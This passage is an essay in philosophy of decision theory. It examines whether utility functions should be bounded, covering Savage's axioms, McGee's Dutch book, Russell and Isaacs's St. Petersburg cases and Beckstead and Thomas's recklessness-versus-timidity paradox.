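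When someone accepts a long shot and isn't misjudging the odds, an experiment can show that any ceiling on her utility must lie above a certain level. But researchers would have to offer her every possible prize to show that a ceiling exists, and see her accept ever longer odds without end to show that none does.

People who refuse one flip and accept a hundred, or whose apparent utility curvature changes with the layout of a questionnaire, don't satisfy the axioms, so any utility function only approximates their choices. Bagaini et al. (2025) compared 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents, including self-reports, records of risky habits and choices between gambles. The measures agreed so little that the researchers questioned whether the measures capture the same thing. An approximate utility function can be useful for predicting who will buy insurance, but two equally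 good approximations can imply opposite choices when the prizes are a billion times better than anything the person has ever been offered.

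## Arguments over whether human values have a ceiling

People's choices can't show whether their utility has a ceiling, because every prize they have been offered was of limited size. A principle that requires or forbids a ceiling might settle the question if people accept it on reflection, but decision theorists have found plausible principles of both kinds.

### Savage's seventh axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in a gamble as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, keeps you dry if it rains and is a nuisance if it doesn't.

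Savage's first six axioms imply that an agent ranks acts with finitely many possible outcomes by their expected utility. The first requires a transitive ranking of all acts. The second, the sure-thing principle, requires her to choose between two acts by ignoring any states in which they have the same outcome. The sixth ensures that she can divide the possible states as finely as she likes, as she could with a long run of coin tosses.

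The seventh axiom extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If a person likes one act at least as much as every outcome a second act could produce, she must like the first act at least as much as the second.

Savage didn't foresee that his axioms imply a ceiling on utility. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) credits the discovery to Savage himself and Peter Fishburn, whose 1970 book on utility theory contains a proof based on St. Petersburg gambles.

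If an agent's utility has no ceiling, there are prizes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, with ruin counted as zero. Let F be the act of tossing a coin until it lands heads and, if the first heads comes on toss n, taking the prize worth at least 2<sup>n</sup>.

1. F is better than every possible outcome. If F paid nothing after the first n tosses, its expected utility would still be at least n, and the real F is at least as good as that. Since n can be any number, no single outcome is as good as F.
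2. Let F+ be the same as F, except that heads on the first toss brings the second prize instead of the first. F+ is better than F in half of the cases and identical in the rest, so by the sure-thing principle the agent strictly prefers F+.
3. F is better than every outcome that F+ could produce, because it is better than every outcome there is. By the seventh axiom, F is therefore at least as good as F+, which contradicts the second step.

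So any agent who satisfies all seven axioms has a utility function with a ceiling. A mirror-image proof shows that it also has a floor.

The first six axioms allow an agent to value lives or paperclips linearly, so the argument for a ceiling depends on the seventh. Under the seventh, F+ can't be the better choice if a woman would rather have F than anything F+ could give her. This looks hard to deny, but if her values have no ceiling, F is also better than anything F itself could give her. Someone who believes that more lives always matter therefore already has a reason to distrust comparisons between a gamble and its outcomes.

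Wakker blames the ceiling on Savage's requirement that the agent rank *all* acts, not on the sixth and seventh axioms, as some critics do. He objects to the requirement because he knows of no sensible complete ranking of gambles with infinite expected utility. His theorem relaxes this requirement but keeps Savage's other axioms. It allows utility functions without a ceiling and still covers many gambles with infinitely many outcomes, including those whose utilities follow a normal distribution.

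Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, would leave out the infinite cases. In their view, such a theory should handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences in total, and these choices don't require the seventh axiom.

This matters for the doubling gamble because each round has only two outcomes, and a plan to play a thousand rounds has only finitely many. So an agent can accept every round without violating any of Savage's first six axioms. Fishburn's result shows that her preferences can't extend to every infinite gamble in the way Savage wanted, but it gives her no reason to think she has misjudged this game.

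### McGee's Dutch book

A more practical argument for a ceiling is that people without one can be led into a certain loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published a Dutch book against them, a set of bets that they would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens.

One such set consists of bets on a coin tossed until it lands heads. In each bet, the agent loses some utilons if the first heads comes on a particular toss, and gains more than twice as many if it comes one toss later.

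| Bet | First heads on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 1/32 |
| All bets, without end | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The fourth bet pays 45 if the first heads comes on toss 5. Every bet has a positive expected value, so she accepts each one. But if she accepts them all, each win is outweighed by a slightly larger loss on the next bet, and she loses one utilon overall no matter which toss gives the first heads.

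The wins are 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on, each more than twice the last. The bookmaker therefore needs an endless supply of ever-larger prizes, just as the owner of a doubling box does. An agent whose utility has a ceiling is safe from him because he eventually has no large enough prize to offer.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reply that such a loss doesn't show the agent is irrational when there are infinitely many bets. The first n bets have an expected gain of ½ − 1/2<sup>n+1</sup> utilons. This rises towards ½ as she adds bets, but falls to −1 if she takes them all. As with Satan's Apple, each addition is an improvement, but taking them all is worse than taking none.

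The reply succeeds against this kind of argument. An agent who could choose her whole collection at once would stop somewhere and expect a profit. Her problem is that she has no best place to stop. A box whose value approaches a limit of 10 utilons creates the same problem, and nobody treats that box as evidence against having a ceiling.

### Two tickets to St. Petersburg

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, get a similar agent into trouble with only two decisions. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to another such game, played with a different coin. Lin goes because the round trip costs her only $50.

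On the stranger's porch, she reads that the other game has just finished and its ticket is worth $16. Swapping would now bring her $116. But her own ticket is still worth more to her than any sum of money, so she keeps it and goes home, having spent $50 for nothing.

Lin would have turned back whatever the other ticket had won, since it was certain to pay some finite sum. So she could have predicted at home that she would refuse the swap. If she does predict it, she still loses money in a second version of the story. This time the stranger will come to her, tell her what her own ticket has won and offer her the unplayed ticket if she adds $100. Lin knows that she would accept, whatever her ticket had won. She would rather not make that trade now, while both games are undecided, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have kept the money by attending and refusing the offer.

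A ceiling protects Lin in both cases. Suppose dollars beyond $1,048,576 are worth nothing to her. Each of the first twenty tosses then adds $1 to the ticket's value, and all later tosses together add another $1, so she values the ticket at $21. On the porch, she happily sells it for $116.

According to Russell and Isaacs, Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you divide the possibilities into a list of cases, even an infinite one, and prefer one option to another in every case, you must prefer that option overall. Lin prefers her own ticket given any outcome of the other game, but she prefers the other ticket given any outcome of her own game. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

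Savage's sure-thing principle is essentially the same rule for finitely many cases. Decision theorists often defend it by pointing out that people who break it choose strategies certain to do worse than an available alternative, or pay to avoid free information. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who finds this defense convincing for finite lists should also find it convincing for infinite ones, because Lin makes the same mistakes.

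The reply to McGee doesn't work as a defence of Lin. It applies when every available strategy does worse than some other, so the agent can't be blamed for choosing one that does. Lin could have stayed at home, and no other strategy was certain to do better. In a second defence, Arntzenius and colleagues argue that each of an agent's decisions can be rational even if together they harm her, because she can't control her later self. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence has nothing to do with infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses people who violate the ordinary sure-thing principle, and expected utility theory loses one of its main supports.

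### Limited preferences

Russell and Isaacs prove that the principle Lin breaks requires a condition they call Limitedness, which falls just short of requiring a ceiling. Limitedness rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. Immunity to doubling boxes is defined in almost the same way, but with ruin as the only baseline. Because Limitedness covers every baseline, it also rules out threats that keep doubling in badness.

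An agent can have limited preferences even if her utilities aren't real numbers. For example, Maggie might prefer going to the park to staying home, but give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small. She values the aquarium infinitely more than the park, so no real-valued utility function fits her choices.

Yet her doublings always run out. If she starts with a 1% chance of the park, she can double it six times, to 64%. The next prize could then be a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium, which she can double another 29 times, to about 54%. A smaller first chance of the aquarium would allow more doublings, so the number she could have is finite but has no upper limit. By contrast, an agent with a ceiling on ordinary utilities can count in advance how many doublings she has left.

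Maggie's preferences could also include something infinitely better than the aquarium, and something infinitely better than that, as long as the series stops. Someone may care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the next day's, even if the days go on forever, but nobody may care infinitely more about each later day than about the one before. Russell and Isaacs find this result surprising and don't claim that intuition supports it.

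Russell and Isaacs are unimpressed by the usual arguments for bounded utility. They find it far from clear that bounded functions are psychologically realistic, as some authors say, and think that even if they were, that wouldn't show what rationality requires. People's reluctance to pay for tiny chances of vast rewards may be as unreliable as the answers in the bird survey, which barely changed with the number of birds. The easier mathematics of bounded functions is no reason to think that anyone's preferences have to fit them. Maggie's case shows that infinite utilities needn't lead to bad choices, contrary to what others have argued.

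Russell and Isaacs end their own case by admitting, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think." They quote McGee, who found it "altogether unreasonable" to suppose that our utility scale should be bounded, even though he had published the Dutch book himself. McGee argued that anyone whose utility has a ceiling must at some point trade a thousand years of utter happiness in the far future for a Snickers bar today. If her ceiling is a trillion Snickers bars above her current utility, at most a trillion such periods can each add as much utility as a bar.

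Russell and Isaacs point out that this assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever happiness lies ahead. That isn't true of every function with a ceiling. Someone whose utility is a bounded function of her *total* lifetime happiness never makes McGee's trade, because a thousand happy years always add more to the total than a bar does, however close she is to her ceiling.

Another example, from Arntzenius and colleagues, doesn't rely on that assumption. Methuselah says he would give up a certain dollar for any nonzero chance of living longer, however small, provided the number of extra years is large enough. This seems coherent, and Russell and Isaacs agree that his preferences seem fine. But no one whose utility has a ceiling can share them. If the ceiling is a trillion times the utility of a dollar, a one-in-two-trillion chance of any lifespan is worth at most half the utility of a dollar.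 Methuselah would make all of Lin's mistakes.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any transitive way of ranking gambles, not just expected utility theory, faces much the same choice. They use the ticket game mentioned earlier, in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more happy year, and the devil repeatedly offers to swap her ticket for one with a slightly smaller chance of working but ten times as many years. After 50,000 swaps, she holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works with a probability of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and she dies that night.

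Each swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** However good a certain payoff is, and however tiny a chance, there is some finite payoff such that the tiny chance of getting it is better.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight cut in its probability. This remains true however strictly one defines "slight".
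- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

To derive this, suppose that a theory isn't timid. The devil can then always improve on the dying woman's ticket by cutting the chance slightly and raising the payoff enough. If he cuts the chance by a thousandth of its current value each time, it falls below one in a million after 13,809 swaps. By transitivity, the last ticket is better than the certain year. He could have started from any payoff and gone down to any chance above zero, so a theory that is transitive and not timid is reckless.

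A theory can escape only by denying transitivity, which would expose its followers to money pumps. Beckstead and Thomas say they aren't inclined to take that option and leave it to others.

Someone who maximises expected utility has transitive preferences, so she must be reckless or timid, depending on whether her utility has a ceiling. If it has no ceiling, she is reckless and exposed to doubling-box gambles, because there is always a prize worth more than a million times what she has, and she prefers a one-in-a-million chance of it. If it has a ceiling, she is timid and immune, because she eventually holds so much that no prize can justify a further cut in her chances.

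Being more cautious about risk won't necessarily protect an agent from these gambles. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent can give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Suppose she squares the chance of winning, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. The devil then has to offer a prize worth more than a trillion times what she has, instead of a million times, but he can still do that unless her utility has a ceiling.

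### The costs of having no ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas extend Savage's problem to every transitive reckless theory, without assuming expected utility. For any payoff, recklessness implies that there is a second payoff such that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third such that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble that offers a half chance of the second payoff, a quarter chance of the third, and so on through the whole series is then better than every outcome it could have.

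A reckless theory must therefore give up one of two principles. The first is that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every outcome the other could produce. The second is that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Beckstead and Thomas find both compelling, especially the second. The timid theories they examine can keep both.

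Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite rewards. A reckless person who wants more years of happy life would give up any finite life for a tiny chance of some much longer one. An infinite life is better still, so she must also give up any finite life for the same tiny chance of living forever. If she thinks there is any chance that some ritual brings eternal life, she will prefer the ritual to every certain finite reward. If she believed that all prizes were finite, she would at least consider how small her chances were before taking a risk.

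### The costs of a ceiling

A ceiling avoids these problems, but Beckstead and Thomas give a longer list of problems with timidity. One of their examples is a choice between two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

B seems obviously better. But suppose that a woman's utility for t happy years is 1 − e<sup>−t/100</sup>. Ten billion years bring her so close to her ceiling of 1 that the extra years in B add less than 1/10<sup>43,000,000</sup>. If a second of misery lowers her utility by as much as her first happy second would raise it, the extra second in B lowers it by about 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. She therefore chooses A, and would do so for any finite number of years in B.

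Her choice depends on how quickly her utility approaches its ceiling. If her utility is t/(t + 1,000), the extra years add about 10<sup>−7</sup>, which outweighs the second of misery, so she chooses B. But if A offered 10<sup>14</sup> years, she would reject B however many years it offered. Any utility function that approaches a ceiling smoothly leads to such a choice at some lifespan, though that lifespan may be too long for anyone to have a practical reason to think about it.

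In the next example, a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer proposes a series of changes. The first raises the number saved to 10,000, but when the machine runs, there is a 1% chance that it saves only 999. The second raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the bad case to 998. Each further change multiplies the usual number by ten and lowers the number in the bad case by one.

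A planner who values saving N people at N/(N + 10) accepts the first five changes and rejects the sixth, even though every change seems well worth making. After five changes, the machine usually saves 100 million people. The sixth would raise this to a billion, but for her the extra 900 million lives don't make up for losing one person in a case that is 99 times less likely. If her values had a higher ceiling, she would accept more changes before refusing one.

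A ceiling can also make a person's choices depend on events that she can't affect, because an improvement adds less value the nearer the world is to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that another galaxy may be full of excellent lives. People here can't influence whether it is, but they can choose between two options. The first creates a certain number of lives if the other galaxy is empty in one particular way, which is a trillion times less likely than its being full. The second creates a trillion times as many lives if the galaxy is full. If a full galaxy already brings the world close enough to the ceiling, a timid theory favours the first option, even though the second would create more lives and is more likely to succeed.

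One could avoid this by counting only the effects of one's own actions, or only what happens nearby. Beckstead and Thomas cite existing objections to both proposals, and think that distance doesn't make excellent lives matter less.

A ceiling does not stop people from betting on long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations also lived very well, but there is a small chance that someone falsified the records and the past was as bad as ours. If the records are true, the world is already so close to its ceiling that helping everyone alive adds almost no value. The utopia's planners may therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records are false. They neglect the likely case because it is already so good, whereas a reckless planner would neglect it in pursuit of an unlikely case that might be even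 better.

The objections are stronger against some limits on value than others. A ceiling on the value of one's own years makes some sense, and Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for a classic defence of it, though they are sceptical. A ceiling on the value of saving lives is harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas are most sceptical of a floor, a limit on how bad things can get, because further years of suffering don't seem to become any less bad. Fishburn's proof and the Countable Sure Thing Principle both require a floor as well as a ceiling, although someone worried only about doubling boxes needs just the ceiling.

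### Better for no one

A defender of the ceiling could agree that every life adds the same value and still have a bounded utility function. The total value of an outcome would have no limit, but she would be so averse to risk that her utility would level off as the total rises. She could say that a billion lives are a million times as valuable as a thousand but refuse to take much risk for the billion.

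Kosonen shows in her thesis that a theory on which value adds up across people and utility is bounded sometimes prescribes a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

A choice between two drugs illustrates the problem. A million people have the same disease. The first drug has a 50% chance of curing all of them and otherwise cures nobody. The second certainly works, but there are only 100,000 doses, which a planner would hand out by lottery. Her utility for N cures is N/(N + 100,000). The first drug has an expected utility of

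½ × 1,000,000/1,100,000 ≈ 0.45,

while the second has a utility of exactly 0.5, so she chooses the second. Each patient now has a 10% chance of a cure and could have had a 50% chance. Every one of them would have preferred the first drug.

The problem gets worse with more patients. If ten billion people have the disease, the first drug's expected utility is still slightly below 0.5, so the planner still chooses the 100,000 doses, which cuts each person's chance of a cure from one in two to one in 100,000. Any ceiling on utility leads to cases like this, because once a certain number of cures gives her half the maximum utility, a 50% chance of more cures can never be better.

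She could reply that the first drug carries a 50% risk of curing nobody, and that avoiding such a disaster is worth something. Many people would sympathize somewhat when the lottery can save a tenth of the patients. They would probably sympathize less when it can save only one in 100,000, and the patients would have little reason to be grateful for her caution. Anyone who thinks a planner should never make everyone's prospects worse must reject her choice in both cases.

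Kosonen's result doesn't affect a ceiling on how much a person cares about her own future, since there is nobody else whose prospects she could worsen. It does matter for values about the welfare of large numbers of other people, which seem the most likely to expose someone to doubling boxes.

Kosonen's thesis doesn't treat the result as proof that utility has no ceiling. She also examines the problems with recklessness and with ignoring small chances, and concludes that rationality can't satisfy every principle that seems compelling in these cases. People who reflect carefully will have to give up at least one of these principles, and they may not all give up the same one.

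### Knowing one's own ceiling

Mestroyer claimed that his values were unbounded. Someone replied that he couldn't tell whether they had no ceiling or just a very high one.

The reply is right about ordinary choices. Suppose one person values N lives at exactly N and another values them at N/(1 + N/10<sup>100</sup>), which has a ceiling of 10<sup>100</sup>. For any number of lives up to 10<sup>50</sup>, their valuations differ by less than one part in 10<sup>49</sup>. Their choices differ clearly only when the stakes are enormous. If each could save 10<sup>100</sup> people for certain, the first would give that up for a 49% chance of saving three times as many. The second would refuse a 49% chance of saving any number.

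Neither man can learn much by imagining that choice, because a person who pictures 10<sup>100</sup> people probably has the same image in mind as when he pictures 10<sup>50</sup>. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our inability to comprehend such payoffs might also explain away some of the intuition against recklessness. If so, it weakens the evidence on both sides, since the feeling that one would always want to save more people and the feeling that one would eventually have had enough are both reactions to numbers nobody can grasp.

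But Mestroyer didn't have to rely on imagined choices, because a person can infer that his values have no ceiling from a general principle, such as that each life matters as much as any other. He can do this without picturing 10<sup>100</sup> people, just as someone can know that the number 10<sup>100</sup> has a successor without picturing the number. This is a reasonable way to learn about one's considered values if one still accepts the principle after reflection.

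The same person usually holds other principles that conflict with this one. He may also believe that nobody should exchange a good life for a chance of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup> of something better, or that a gamble can't be better than everything it could produce. His values may have no ceiling if he gives up one of these, but they may have one if he decides instead that additional lives matter less once there are enough of them. He therefore can't work out whether his values have a ceiling from the first principle alone.

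Others objected that nobody may adopt a ceiling merely to escape a puzzle, because a utility function is supposed to describe what an agent cares about. If a woman cares about each additional life as much as the last, adopting a ceiling would make her act against her own values. Russell and Isaacs similarly say that theorists who artificially restrict the possible preferences don't help anyone understand which preferences are rational.

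The objection applies to someone who keeps her old values and changes only the numbers, not to someone who changes her mind about what matters. If a woman follows the devil's swaps to the end, finds the last ticket unacceptable and concludes that she never wanted extra years as much as she had thought, she has learned about her preferences. Her conclusion is as legitimate as Mestroyer's, provided she would also stand by the choices it commits her to, such as A over B in the coin toss.

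She may well remain unsure which of the two positions is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she handles doubts about her values by maximising expected utility, any confidence at all in a reckless view will make her reckless.

Suppose she is 99% sure that N Earths are worth N/(N + 1) to her and 1% sure that they are worth N. Averaging the two gives

0.99 × N/(N + 1) + 0.01 × N.

One Earth is worth 0.505 on this scale. That value doubles at about 10.6 Earths, again at about 104 and again at about 305, and keeps doubling without end. At first, each doubling takes many times more Earths because she is nearly certain that she has a ceiling. Later, the 1% chance that she has none accounts for most of the added value, so each doubling takes only about twice as many Earths.

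The average depends on how she compares units between the two views, and neither view implies that one Earth on the first scale is worth half as much as one Earth on the second. Choosing different units moves the doublings to different numbers of Earths, but under the simple average she remains exposed if she gives the linear view any weight, so she is immune only if she is certain that her values have a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas mention other approaches to moral uncertainty that avoid this result.
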